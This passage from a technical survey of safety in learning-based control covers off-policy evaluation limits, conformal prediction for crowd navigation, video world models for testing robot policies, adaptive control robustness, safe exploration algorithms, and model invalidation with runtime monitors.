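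In their setting, a controller earns a reward at each of H steps, and its value is the expected total. They assume that, for every controller, the expected remaining total from any state and input is a weighted sum of d known features. They also assume that the record covers all the features as evenly as possible. For a single step, ordinary regression would then need only a modest number of samples. For H steps, any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to

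(d/2)ᴴ

to estimate a controller's value to within a fixed error with probability 0.9. For d = 8, this expression is about a million for 10 steps and about a trillion for 20.

The recorded data can cover every feature and still not include the states the new controller visits. An algorithm then has to infer the values of those states from other states, working backwards from the end of the run, and each step can multiply the error. If the error doubles at each step, it grows about a thousandfold over ten steps. To offset that growth, the original error must be a thousand times smaller, which takes about a million times as many samples.

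This is a worst case, and many real problems are easier. But the hard examples are fairly simple, with only two possible inputs and a number of states that grows only in proportion to dH. Wang and colleagues conclude that efficient evaluation needs much stronger conditions, either on the features or on how closely the data resemble what the new controller would produce.

The concentrability coefficient is one measure of resemblance. Informally, it is the largest ratio between how often a situation occurs under the new controller and how often it appears in the record. If the new controller would spend 20% of its time in situations that make up 0.1% of the record, the coefficient is at least 200. For the system recorded under u = −0.7x, switching the input off makes the coefficient infinite, because the record contains no case with x = 1 and u = 0. Wang and colleagues report that Xie and Jiang's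 algorithm needs no extra condition on the features but requires a strict version of this coefficient to be bounded.

An engineer can also design the new controller to stay near the old data. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, explains that controllers tend to exploit a learned model's errors by choosing actions that look good only because the model mispredicts their effects. A machine can be in a well-recorded state from which every continuation leads away from the data, so checking one step ahead is not enough. Kang's "Lyapunov density model" rates each pair of state and action by the highest data density that the machine can stay above from then on. Suppose a cart's present state has a density of 0.5, but the cart is moving so fast that it must pass through a state with a density of 0.01. Its present state is rated 0.01, so a controller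 with a threshold of 0.1 would have slowed the cart earlier.

The threshold can be too low or too high. In Kang's example of a simulated hopping robot, the robot exploited model errors and fell when the threshold was low, and stood still when it was high. The density model also has to be learned from data, which weakens its guarantee.

Staying near the data protects against only some of the errors described above. The engineer would not switch off the input to the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u, because the record contains no such action. But the engineer could still make the error caused by the draught. The log may contain many cases with u = 0.5, but the operator chose that setting only in a draught, and it has a different effect in still air.

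### Surroundings that react to the controller

People and other vehicles respond to a robot, so a new plan can change their behavior as well as the robot's. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) describes an earlier planner that used conformal prediction to decide how far to stay from pedestrians. The planner's calibration data came from simulated people with no robot among them, so the guarantee no longer held once people adjusted to a robot. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls such a change an endogenous distribution shift, because the controller causes it.

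The engineer faces a circular problem. The plan depends on how uncertain the pedestrian's path is, and the path depends on the plan. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, address it by updating the plan in episodes:

1. Start with a radius around the pedestrian's predicted path that is large enough to be safe, such as 2 m, and plan a route that stays outside it.
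2. Follow the plan many times, and record the pedestrian's largest deviation from the predicted path in each run.
3. Calculate the conformal radius q from these deviations.
4. Add a margin for how much the pedestrian's path could change under the next plan.
5. Make a new plan with the resulting radius, and repeat from step 2.

Each run contributes a single number, its largest deviation, so the coverage applies to the whole run without adding up probabilities over its steps.

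The margin in step 4 comes from Lipschitz constants, which limit how much the pedestrian's path can change when the plan changes, and how much the plan can change when the radius does. Together they give κ, the largest possible change in the path per metre of change in the radius. Suppose the current radius is 2 m, q is 0.8 m and κ is 0.5. The next radius is then 1.2 m, because reducing the radius by 0.8 m could change the path by up to 0.4 m, and 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2.

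Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per episode and a target of 90% coverage. The method maintained the target coverage while the radius shrank to about 0.78. When they recalibrated in every episode but left out the margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and then recovered. Coverage also fell close to zero when they calibrated only once.

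In a second, less demanding simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others and avoided collisions in every test, with or without the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other aircraft, which had learned to avoid collisions and changed their behavior little. The radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m and settled there. Their convergence theorem does not explain why it settled, because the theorem requires κ below 1/3 and they used 0.6. The safety guarantee needs only κ below 1, which 0.6 satisfies.

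The method's weak point is that it needs a Lipschitz constant for the pedestrian. In the simulation, the pedestrian moved away from the car according to a smooth formula. A real pedestrian at a crossing decides whether to go or wait, and a slightly faster car may change that decision, causing a jump in the pedestrian's behavior. The paper allows the constant to be estimated from data, but this has the same problem as estimating a heater's steepest slope. The method does show which number the engineer must justify, and the tests show what can happen without the margin.

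*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) also treats each conformal threshold as valid only for the controller that produced its data, and it requires a declared limit on how far a new controller can shift the errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares what related methods guarantee. Some guarantee coverage after every update, while others guarantee only that repeated updates converge or that coverage is correct on average over the long run. A long-run average is weak protection because a method with 90% coverage over 1,000 runs could miss in every one of the first 100.

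### Predicting a robot's behavior with generated video

A learned world model predicts how a robot's surroundings will respond to its actions, and recent ones often do so by generating video. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on recordings of robots. The model starts with images from the robot's four cameras and generates what the cameras would show as the robot moves. The controller uses the generated images to choose the robot's next movements, so the closed loop is entirely simulated.

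The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, covering eight versions of the controller and five tasks, such as putting grapes into a box. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the controllers accurately but underestimated their success rates.

The team also changed the scenes by adding coloured cloths, unfamiliar soft toys or new objects for the robot to handle. For the controller that did best in familiar scenes, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across these kinds of change. All the controllers did badly with new objects, which made them harder to tell apart.

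Predicted rates can correlate highly with the real rates and still be wrong. If the real rates are 40%, 60% and 80%, predictions of 20%, 30% and 40% have a correlation of exactly 1. Those predictions are good enough for choosing the best of three controllers, but a safety analysis needs a limit on the failure rate itself. The familiar-scene tests also used only 80 combinations of scene and instruction, too few to measure rare accidents.

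The team also used the model to look for dangerous behavior by adding hazards such as knives to the images, and reproduced some of the failures on a real robot. As with other searches for failures, a real trial can confirm a failure the model predicts, but a video in which nothing goes wrong does not show that the robot is safe.

Predicting too little success at least errs on the side of caution. *ProWorld* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which the robot misses an object but the generated video shows it lifting the object. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the effect for three two-armed tasks. A line fitted to the baseline predictions gives a success rate of about 18% when the true rate is 10%. Its own model reduced the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points, though the comparison was with a physics simulator, not real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026)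 made the comparison with real robots and found a correlation of 0.983 for six controllers, each evaluated on the same 90 sessions.

Robot recordings often come from skilled demonstrations, which contain few missed grasps. This may explain why models trained on them predict a successful lift after a missed grasp. *ProWorld* adds simulated failures to its training data to reduce this error, so its predictions after a missed grasp depend partly on how realistically the simulator models missed grasps.

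## What a controller that learns while acting must know beforehand

Some controllers learn while running the machine, so they choose their first actions with almost no data. Guo (2003) distinguishes what an engineer knows before control begins from what the system's behavior reveals during control. Information gained during control can replace much of the prior knowledge, but it arrives only after the controller has acted.

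### Adjusting a controller during operation

Adaptive control adjusts a controller's settings continually in response to the machine's measured behavior. Much of its theory uses continuous time, where an equation gives the rate of change of the state, written ẋ, instead of the next state. A simple example is

ẋ = ax + u

where the engineer does not know a. If a is positive and the input is zero, x grows without limit. The controller u = −kx makes x shrink as long as the gain k is larger than a. An adaptive controller can start with k = 0 and raise the gain at the rate

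k̇ = x²

The gain keeps rising until it exceeds a. Then x shrinks towards zero and k levels off.

The quantity x² + (k − a)² never changes, because its rate of change is 2(a − k)x² + 2(k − a)x² = 0. So neither x nor k can grow without limit, whatever a is.

The same quantity gives the highest value x reaches. If a is positive, a state that starts at 1 peaks at √(1 + a²), which is about 3.2 for a = 3 and about 10 for a = 10. The controller works for every a, but an engineer who doesn't know an upper limit on a can't put one on the peak.

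### The four classical assumptions

By about 1980, several groups had proved that adaptive controllers could stabilise much more general linear systems with unknown coefficients. Their proofs typically required the engineer to know four things:

- The sign of the input's effect, meaning whether more input pushes the output up or down. If the system above were ẋ = 3x − u, the same controller would push x the wrong way and then raise its gain in response. Starting from 1, x would become infinite after about 0.62 units of time.
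- An upper limit on the system's order, which is its number of state variables. The controller needs enough adjustable settings for a system of that order.
- The relative degree, which describes how directly the input acts on the output. The force on a cart changes its speed directly but changes its position only through the speed, so the relative degree is 1 for speed and 2 for position. In discrete time, it is the number of steps before an input affects the output.
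- Stable zero dynamics, meaning that the rest of the system settles down while the controller holds the output at zero. In the system y⁺ = z + u, z⁺ = 2z + y, a controller can hold the output y at zero by setting u = −z. But z then doubles at every step, and so does the input.

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) singles out the assumption that the relative degree is known, which all these proofs share, as very restrictive. The relative degree depends on the system's high-frequency response, where models of physical systems become inaccurate.

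### Which assumptions proved dispensable

Roger Nussbaum showed in 1983 that an adaptive controller does not need to know the sign of the input's effect. For the system ẋ = ax + bu, where b may be positive or negative, a standard version of his idea is

u = k² cos(k) x, with k̇ = x²

As k rises, cos(k) alternates between positive and negative, so the controller pushes first one way and then the other. The factor k² makes each push stronger than the last. Eventually a push has the right sign and enough strength to bring x to zero, and k stops rising.

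The peak is larger when the controller doesn't know the sign of b. With a = 1 and a start at x = 1, the controller that knows the sign lets x rise to about 1.4. The controller that doesn't know it lets x rise to about 2.3 if b = 1 and 7.1 if b = −1. With a = 10 and b = −1, it lets x rise to more than 21.

In 1985 Bengt Mårtensson proved that the engineer needs to know only the order of some linear controller that would stabilise the system. A controller's order is the number of variables it stores internally, so a plain gain such as u = −kx has order zero. Mårtensson's adaptive controller moves along a path that comes arbitrarily close to every linear controller of the given order, and keeps moving while the inputs and outputs remain large. It eventually gets close enough to one that stabilises the system, and settles there.

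This theorem shows what is possible, but it provides little safety in practice, because the search may try many controllers that make matters worse before it finds a good one. If one of them multiplies the state by 1.5 at each step, the state grows more than 3,000-fold in twenty steps. A real machine would hit the limits of its motors or break long before that, and the linear equations behind the proof would no longer describe it.

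### Fast dynamics that the model leaves out

Even the algorithms that used all four assumptions had a serious weakness, because the assumptions are false for almost any real machine. Every machine has small, fast effects that engineers leave out of their models, such as the flexing of a shaft or the lag of a sensor. These effects change the order and usually the relative degree.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, demonstrated the problem with a small simulated system. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) corrected errors in those simulations, and the numbers below come from the corrected versions. The main part of the system is

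ẏ = −y + 2u

The simulation adds a fast part whose transients die away about fifteen times as quickly as those of the main part. The controller is u = k₁r − k₂y, where r is the command that the output y should follow. It adjusts both gains to make the output behave like ẏ = −3y + 3r. Without the fast part, k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = 1 would achieve this exactly, and the gains start nearby, at 1.14 and 0.65.

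According to the simple model, the loop is stable for every positive k₂. With the fast part included, the loop becomes unstable when k₂ exceeds about 17. The adaptation rule is based on the simple model and does nothing to keep k₂ below that value.

| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
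| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output appears to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | Constant 3 | Output settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, about 2.6 cycles per second, the system's response lags half a cycle behind the input, so a correction reinforces the error it should reduce. An engineer can avoid commands at that frequency but cannot prevent disturbances at it.

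In the last two rows, the process is slower. The disturbance prevents the error from reaching zero, so the algorithm keeps adjusting the gains. With r = 2, every pair of gains with k₁ − k₂ = 0.5 gives the correct steady output, so k₁ = 10.5 and k₂ = 10 give the same steady output as k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = 1. The gains can drift along this line with hardly any visible effect until k₂ is too large, so an engineer who watches only the output might approve the controller shortly before it fails.

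Rohrs and colleagues found that a smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time. They expected any persistent sinusoidal disturbance to cause instability eventually, unless the command varied enough to counteract the drift.

In a commentary on Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström explained that a constant command leaves a whole line of equilibrium points for the two gains, while a sinusoidal command leaves only one. He suggested monitoring how informative the input is. When it is not informative enough, the controller can add small variations to it or stop adapting. But the variations need enough energy at low frequencies, and even then the system may tolerate only extremely small model errors.

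In 1983, Rohrs and colleagues wrote that the algorithms could not be considered serious practical alternatives to other methods unless somebody solved these problems. By 1985 they had softened this conclusion and accepted the algorithms where a known stable backup controller, or some other safety net, could guarantee stability.

### The robust modifications

A timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) shows a series of modifications to counteract these instabilities, followed by wide industrial use of adaptive control and renewed interest from aerospace. Three common modifications limit the drift of the gains in different ways. To illustrate them with this section's first example, suppose the sensor reading of x switches rapidly between 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low. The rule k̇ = x² uses the reading, so k keeps rising by about 0.01 per unit of time after x has settled.

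A dead zone stops the adaptation when the reading is small. If the controller ignores readings of size 0.1 or less, the flicker alone can no longer raise k. But the engineer has to know the size of the sensor error, and drift resumes if the real error is 0.2.

Projection keeps the gain within a declared range, such as 0 to 10. This range must include a gain that stabilises the machine, and every gain in it should be tolerable with the fast dynamics present. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a form of projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems whose states the controller can measure. Their proof removes an earlier restriction on the starting conditions.

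Leakage pulls the gain back towards a chosen value, as in k̇ = x² − 0.01k. This prevents unlimited drift, but x no longer converges exactly to zero. With a = 3 and a perfect sensor, x settles about 0.17 from zero, because only a persistent error keeps the gain from decaying.

### The steepest unknown response that feedback can control

Classical adaptive control assumes a linear system with unknown coefficients. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, asked what feedback can achieve when the form of the response is unknown too. They studied a system with one state, which the controller observes at each step:

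x⁺ = f(x) + u + w

The noise w is bounded, but the engineer need not know the bound. The class contains every function f from the real numbers to the real numbers that satisfies

lim_{α→∞} sup |f(x) − f(x′)| / (|x − x′| + α) ≤ L

where "sup" means the least upper bound over all pairs x and x′. The left side is the generalised Lipschitz norm. Because α becomes very large, the norm ignores jumps of limited size and measures only how steep the function is over long distances. The class includes every function with an ordinary Lipschitz constant of at most L, and every bounded function, whose norm is zero.

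Xie and Guo proved that the threshold for L is 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. If L is below this number, one feedback law keeps the state and input bounded for every f in the class. If L is at or above it, then for every feedback law and every starting state, some f in the class makes the state or input grow without bound. The feedback law can use the whole history of states in any way, so no learning algorithm can raise the threshold.

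A calculation without noise shows where the number comes from. Suppose the states visited so far span an interval of length R, and the latest state extended that interval by a. The nearest earlier state is then a distance a away, so the controller's estimate of f at the latest state can be wrong by La. The cautious choice is to aim for the middle of the interval. The next state can miss the middle by La, and the edge is only R/2 from the middle, so the interval can grow by a further

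La − R/2

If this is negative, the next state lands inside the interval and the growth stops. Suppose R and a both start at 1. For L = 2.5, the next extensions are 2, 3.5, 5.5, 7.75, 9.5, 9.1 and 3.6, then growth stops with the interval 42 long. For L = 3, the extensions come ever closer to doubling each time, and after ten more steps the interval is over 3,900 long. The threshold between growth that stops and growth that continues forever is exactly L = 3/2 + √2.

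Even below the limit, "stable" means only that the state stays bounded. A machine with L = 2.5 might range over an interval 42 times as long as the first one, which could endanger someone standing next to it.

Knowing more about f can raise the limit. If the engineer knows that f(−x) = f(x), each observation also gives the value at the opposite state, and the same calculation gives a limit of 4. Knowing the form of the response helps even more. The function f(x) = 10x has a slope far above 2.91, but an engineer who knows that f is linear can find the coefficient from one noise-free transition and cancel the function's effect at the next step.

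The controller's sampling rate also matters. Xie and Guo describe earlier results showing that a controller can stabilise a continuous-time system with an unknown nonlinear response if it samples the state often enough, but generally cannot if the sampling period is too long. Zhang and Guo, in *A limit to the capability of feedback*, extend the impossibility result to systems whose next output depends on several past outputs.

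### What makes the first action safe

A controller that eventually succeeds may still cause an accident while it is learning. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* aims to guarantee that the controller makes only finitely many mistakes on any system in a declared class. This suits tasks where a mistake is a temporary loss of accuracy. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, study a learner that fails, restarts and tries again. They show that it needs to rule out only the dangerous actions its intended controller would otherwise choose, so it need not explore everything. Both approaches are reasonable in a simulator, but on many real machines even the first failure is unacceptable.

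*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2024) requires safety from the first experiment. The engineer specifies a set of possible systems and chooses the state from which each experiment starts. A starting state is safe for T steps if every system in the set that is still consistent with the data would stay in the safe region for T steps from that state.

Suppose the system is x⁺ = ax and the safe region runs from −1 to 1. If a can be any number, the only safe start is x = 0. The next state is then 0 whatever a is, so the engineer cannot learn a safely. If the engineer knows that a lies between −2 and 2, a start at 0.5 is safe for one step. If the next state is 0.75, then a is 1.5, and the engineer now knows that every start up to about 0.67 is safe for one step.

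Safety for one step is useful only if somebody can stop the machine after that step. Starting from 0.5 with a = 1.5, the system reaches 1.125 on the second step, which is outside the safe region. To be safe for two steps under every a between −2 and 2, the starting point must lie within 0.25 of zero, and only zero itself is safe forever.

Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm for safely learning noise-free linear systems with n state variables when each experiment lasts one step. If flat boundaries enclose both the safe region and the declared set of systems, the algorithm either learns the system exactly from at most n experiments or proves that safe learning is impossible. With two-step experiments, about n/2 are usually enough. With experiments of unlimited length, one is usually enough, but only if every system in the declared set is stable. They extend some of the results to bounded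 noise and to systems with a limited nonlinear part. The engineer must still be able to place the machine in the chosen starting state.

### Expanding a known safe region

Berkenkamp and colleagues start with a controller that works in a small region and use data to enlarge that region. The engineer supplies:

- a rough model of the machine;
- Lipschitz constants for the model, for its unknown error and for every controller the algorithm may try;
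- error bars that contain the true next state for all states and inputs at once, with probability at least 1 − δ;
- a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else;
- an initial controller that brings the machine to the goal from every state in a small region.

For a mechanical system, energy is often a good choice for v. If the closed loop lowers v at every step from every state with v(x) ≤ c except the goal, then a machine that starts in this set of states stays in it and approaches the goal. The set is called a region of attraction.

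The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Improve the controller using the current model.
2. At each point of a grid, calculate the highest value that v could have at the next state. Find the largest c for which v is certain to fall by more than a required margin at all grid points with v(x) ≤ c.
3. Within this region, consider the pairs of state and input whose next state would certainly stay in the region. Choose the pair with the most uncertain outcome.
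4. Drive the machine to that state with the current controller, and try the input.
5. Add the result to the data and update the model.

The margin in step 2 covers the states between grid points. It equals L_Δτ, where τ is the grid's covering radius and

L_Δ = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

On the right, L_v, L_f and L_π are the constants of the Lyapunov function, the machine and the controller. If L_v = 1, L_f = 1.2, L_π = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, v must fall by more than 0.028 at each grid point.

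Very close to the goal, v cannot decrease by 0.028 because it is already below that value and cannot become negative. The algorithm treats the decrease in the initial safe region as given, so safety there depends on the controller the engineer supplied. That controller can also bring the machine back from the first experiments. Later, the improved controller does this whenever the machine reaches the edge of the certified region.

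Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, given a valid limit on the kernel norm of the model's error, an idealised version of the algorithm never leaves the true region of attraction, with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that after finitely many measurements it has explored nearly as much as an algorithm with almost exact knowledge of the outcomes inside its safe region. This second result assumes the controller can reach every state it chooses to test.

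They tested a practical version on balancing a simulated pendulum upright. The rough model had too small a mass and no friction. After 50 data points the certified region was much larger, and the pendulum never fell. But the theoretical error bars were too wide for efficient learning, so the experiment used a multiplier of 2, the same guess that led to unsafe trials in Fiedler and colleagues' tests of SafeOpt. The resulting guarantee holds for each state separately, not for all states at once. The grid also makes the method impractical for machines with many state variables.

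### Weaker requirements for a backup

Three methods from 2025 reduce what the engineer must supply at the start. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) needs no model of the machine, but it requires at least one control known to be safe and one known to end where the engineer can reset the machine. The method then tries similar controls and longer runs, using error bars on the probabilities of staying safe and of ending in the reset region. In the simplest case, the engineer knows only that the machine is safe and resettable when it starts, and the method extends the runs from there.

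Brogat-Motte and colleagues' method assumes that the probabilities of the machine's states vary smoothly with time and with the control's settings, and it needs upper limits on kernel norms. They suggest overestimating any limit that is unknown, which is safe but slows exploration.

Their definition of safety is also weaker than it may appear. It requires that, at each moment considered separately, the machine be in the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε. Like a limit on the probability of failure at each step, it can be met even if every run leaves the safe region at some point.

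Resets are often impractical for a drone in flight or a car on a track. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a controller that learns from one continuous run. Each plan must satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe set for every system that fits the data. The machine doesn't have to actually return to the safe set, because it can switch to a new plan that also ends there.

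Within these limits, the controller chooses a plan that would reach an informative state under at least one of the possible systems. The machine then either follows the predicted path and gathers data at that state, or departs significantly from the path, which is also informative. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the controller learns the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time, although noise limits how fine that accuracy can be. They assume a known limit on the kernel norm, bounded noise, Lipschitz continuity and the initial safe set. The method cannot discover a safe way of operating if every gradual change from the current one to it passes through unsafe behavior. They demonstrated the method on simulated car racing and drone navigation.

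*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) requires no backup controller or initial data. The engineer supplies a control barrier function h, which is at least 0 in the safe region and negative outside it. For every state, there must be an input that keeps h from falling too fast, with a margin of ε, but the engineer does not need to know which input it is.

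The controller uses a safe input as long as the model is accurate enough to identify one. When it can no longer find an input that is certain to be safe, it tries the input with the best optimistic estimate for h. After a short time it measures the result, updates the model and checks again for a safe input. Capone and colleagues prove that a limited number of these trials is enough to find one, and that the machine cannot reach the edge of the safe region before it is found if each trial is short enough.

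Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from the edge of the safe region and cannot move faster than 2 m/s, so it needs at least 0.25 seconds to leave. If it may need 100 trials, each can last at most 2.5 milliseconds. The paper's theorem is printed with a minimum duration for each trial, but the argument requires a maximum, which is consistent with the frequent sampling recommended in the explanation beside it. The number of trials that may be needed grows roughly with the square of β/ε, where β is the multiplier for the error bars, so a cautious limit on the kernel norm, which increases β, can require extremely fast sampling.

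Capone and colleagues tested the method in simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter, starting without data or a useful model. The proof also assumes a known maximum speed, a known limit on the kernel norm, suitable noise and a start well inside the safe region. The barrier function may be the hardest assumption to justify, because the unknown dynamics determine whether a safe input exists in every state. A car's brakes may provide such an input on a dry road, but on ice the controller could try every available input and still leave the safe region.

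## Testing assumptions with data and during operation

An engineer can test a declared assumption against data, both before the machine goes into service and while it runs. The data can show that the assumption is false but can't prove it true. A slope limit, for example, applies to every pair of temperatures. One pair that breaks the limit is enough to refute it, but even if every tested pair stays within the limit, an untested pair might still break it.

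The tank's eleven readings rule out a straight-line response and every slope limit L below 0.5. They fit both L = 1 and L = 2, but the analysis certifies the tank only for L = 1. A thousand more readings on the straight lines between the existing ones would not rule out either value. But the choice between them would no longer matter, because the readings would be close enough together for the analysis to certify the tank for L = 2 as well.

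A contradiction also doesn't show which assumption is false. If the engineer assumes that L = 0.45 and that the thermometer is perfect, the readings contradict the two assumptions together. Either allowing a thermometer error of 0.01 or raising L to 0.5 removes the contradiction.

### Model invalidation

Control engineers call the general form of this test "model invalidation." Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, apply it to linear models with uncertainty from both noise added to the signals and perturbations, which are errors in the modelled response. They ask whether the model can reproduce the record exactly with some noise and perturbation within the declared bounds. If it cannot, the engineer rejects the model.

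For example, suppose the model is

x⁺ = (0.9 + δ)x + w

where the perturbation δ is at most 0.05 in size and the noise w at most 0.02. If the state goes from 1 to 0.96, the part 0.9x leaves 0.06 unexplained. The bounds allow up to 0.07, so the model survives. If the state goes from 2 to 1.93, the unexplained part is 0.13 and the bounds allow only 0.12, so the engineer must reject the model.

Dividing the unexplained part by the allowed part shows how close each record comes to refuting the model. The ratio is 0.86 for the first transition and 1.08 for the second. Smith and Doyle similarly look for the smallest noise and perturbation that would explain a record. For a large class of models, this is a quadratic optimisation problem.

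The measurements don't determine how much of the unexplained part is noise and how much is perturbation, and the system's safety can depend on the split. Suppose the state goes from 1 to 1.05, which leaves 0.15 unexplained. If this is all noise, and the noise never exceeds 0.15, the state always stays below 1.5. If it is all perturbation, the state grows by 5% a step without limit. Smith and Doyle write that engineers run many experiments to separate the two. In this example, starting at x = 0 would measure the noise alone, because the perturbation δ has no effect there.

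Their version of the test requires frequency-domain measurements and unknown signals of bounded energy, which they admit greatly restricts the choice of experiments. *A Time-Domain Approach to Model Validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) works in the time domain instead. *Model validation for nonlinear feedback systems* extends the test to models with nonlinear feedback and to time-varying perturbations.

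Smith and Doyle consider "model validation" a misleading name, because an experiment can only invalidate a model. They think a model that explains every experiment so far deserves some confidence, but that its success provides "little hard information" about whether it applies to the machine. An experiment provides the most information when the model could easily have failed it. For the tank, a reading at 0.55 is a much better safety test than one at 0.05, because at 0.05 even L = 5 would keep the next temperature below 1.

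### How far an assumption can weaken

Sensitivity analysis means finding the weakest assumption under which a certificate still holds, which for the tank is L = 1.4. If the engineer declares L = 1, the margin is 0.4, or 40% of the declared value.

Evidence from outside the record then has to exclude only values of L above 1.4. If the tank's temperature limit were 0.95 instead of 1, the certificate would need L ≤ 0.4, which the readings rule out, so the engineer would know that no slope limit could justify a certificate from these readings.

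A sensitivity analysis also shows where to take the next reading, which here is in the tightest gap, between 0.5 and 0.6. If a new reading at 0.55 is again 0.93, the weakest sufficient assumption rises from 1.4 to 1.6, and the gap between 0.6 and 0.7 becomes the tightest.

If an assumption has two declared numbers, the engineer can scale both by the same factor. Suppose L = 1 and the thermometer error is at most 0.01. The certificate holds as long as the error bound plus 0.05L is at most 0.07. The declared values give 0.06, so both could be about 1.17 times as large and the certificate would still hold. If both were less than about 0.48 times their declared values, the readings would contradict the assumption.

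A margin is not a probability, and it gives little protection against a different kind of fault. For example, a sticking relay could produce the spike at 0.55, which is far steeper than any of these limits allows.

### From an assumption to a runtime monitor

The machine can keep testing an assumption after it enters service. The certificate for the warehouse cart relied on full braking slowing it by at least 2 m/s every second. If the speed sensor is exact, a runtime monitor for this assumption works as follows:

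1. The engineer turns the assumption into a condition on measured quantities. Over a step of 0.1 seconds with the brakes fully on, the speed must fall by at least 0.2 m/s.
2. The monitor compares each recorded braking step with this condition.
3. If a step violates the condition, the monitor switches to a fallback, such as limiting the cart to 1 m/s until somebody has inspected it.

On the wet floor, braking reduces the speed by only 0.15 m/s per step, so the monitor detects the problem after one step. At 1 m/s, the cart needs about 0.63 m to stop on this floor, including the delay and sensor error, which is well within the 1.6 m at which it reacts.

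Finding the right condition is harder for a complicated system. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive conditions by mathematical proof from a model that somebody has already proved safe. Their running example is a water tank whose controller chooses an inflow or outflow f of up to 1 litre per second, at least once every ε seconds. The tank overflows above a level m. If x is the old level and t is the time since the last decision, the monitor checks that

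- f is between −1 and (m − x)/ε;
- the new level is x + ft;
- neither level is negative and t is at most ε.

Suppose, with levels in litres, that m = 10, x = 9 and ε = 1, and the controller chooses f = 0.4. After one second the level should be 9.4. If the sensor shows 9.6, the model is wrong, perhaps because a valve is leaking, even though the tank is not overflowing and the controller's choice was allowed. A practical monitor allows small deviations from the predicted level.

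Mitsch and Platzer use three monitors, because a simpler overflow alarm would sound only once the water was over the edge. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves and replaces a bad one. A model monitor compares what happened with what the model allows. A prediction monitor checks whether a deviation of limited size could make the system unsafe before the next check. For example, if the real flow may exceed the chosen one by 0.2 litres per second, the controller can safely choose at most 0.3 litres per second when the tank holds 9.5 litres.

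*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes checking the model during operation as an extension of Simplex, an older design whose monitors check only the safety of the controls. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) turned verified models into verified controller software with monitors and tested it on ordinary robot hardware. The model of the physical environment still has to be trusted, but the monitors check it during operation.

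ModelPlex starts from a written model, but a monitor can check a black-box learner's slope limit in a similar way, by testing whether each new transition is consistent with all the earlier ones. Suppose the tank's thermometer is accurate to within 0.01, and a temperature of 0.5, which used to lead to 0.93, now leads to 0.97. The two results differ by 0.04, but errors of 0.01 can explain a difference of at most 0.02, so either the thermometer or the tank has changed. The monitor raises the alarm while the tank is still below its temperature limit.

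### Sensor errors and slow drift

A monitor receives sensor measurements, which can differ from the true values. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, therefore check whether any true values within the sensor's error of the measurements would fit the model. In one of their examples, an aircraft avoids another whose speed is assumed constant and measured to within 0.1. Two successive measurements of a constant speed can differ by at most 0.2, so a larger difference triggers an alarm.

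A monitor that compares only successive measurements can miss a slow change. If the measured speeds are 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, each differs from the last by 0.1, and the monitor would accept such a rise indefinitely. Mitsch and Platzer's monitor instead tracks the range of true speeds consistent with all measurements so far. The first measurement allows 0.35 to 0.55, the second narrows this to 0.45 to 0.55, and the third leaves only 0.55. The fourth allows only 0.65 to 0.85, so no constant speed fits all four measurements and their monitor raises the alarm.

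This method assumes that the sensor's error stays within its declared limit. It can check an unmeasured quantity only through its effect on measured ones. A car can detect wheel slip by comparing its change of speed with the commanded acceleration, but only after the wheels have slipped. If a crack in the tank's wall doesn't affect the water temperature until the wall breaks, a temperature monitor can't detect it before then.

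### Keeping several candidate models

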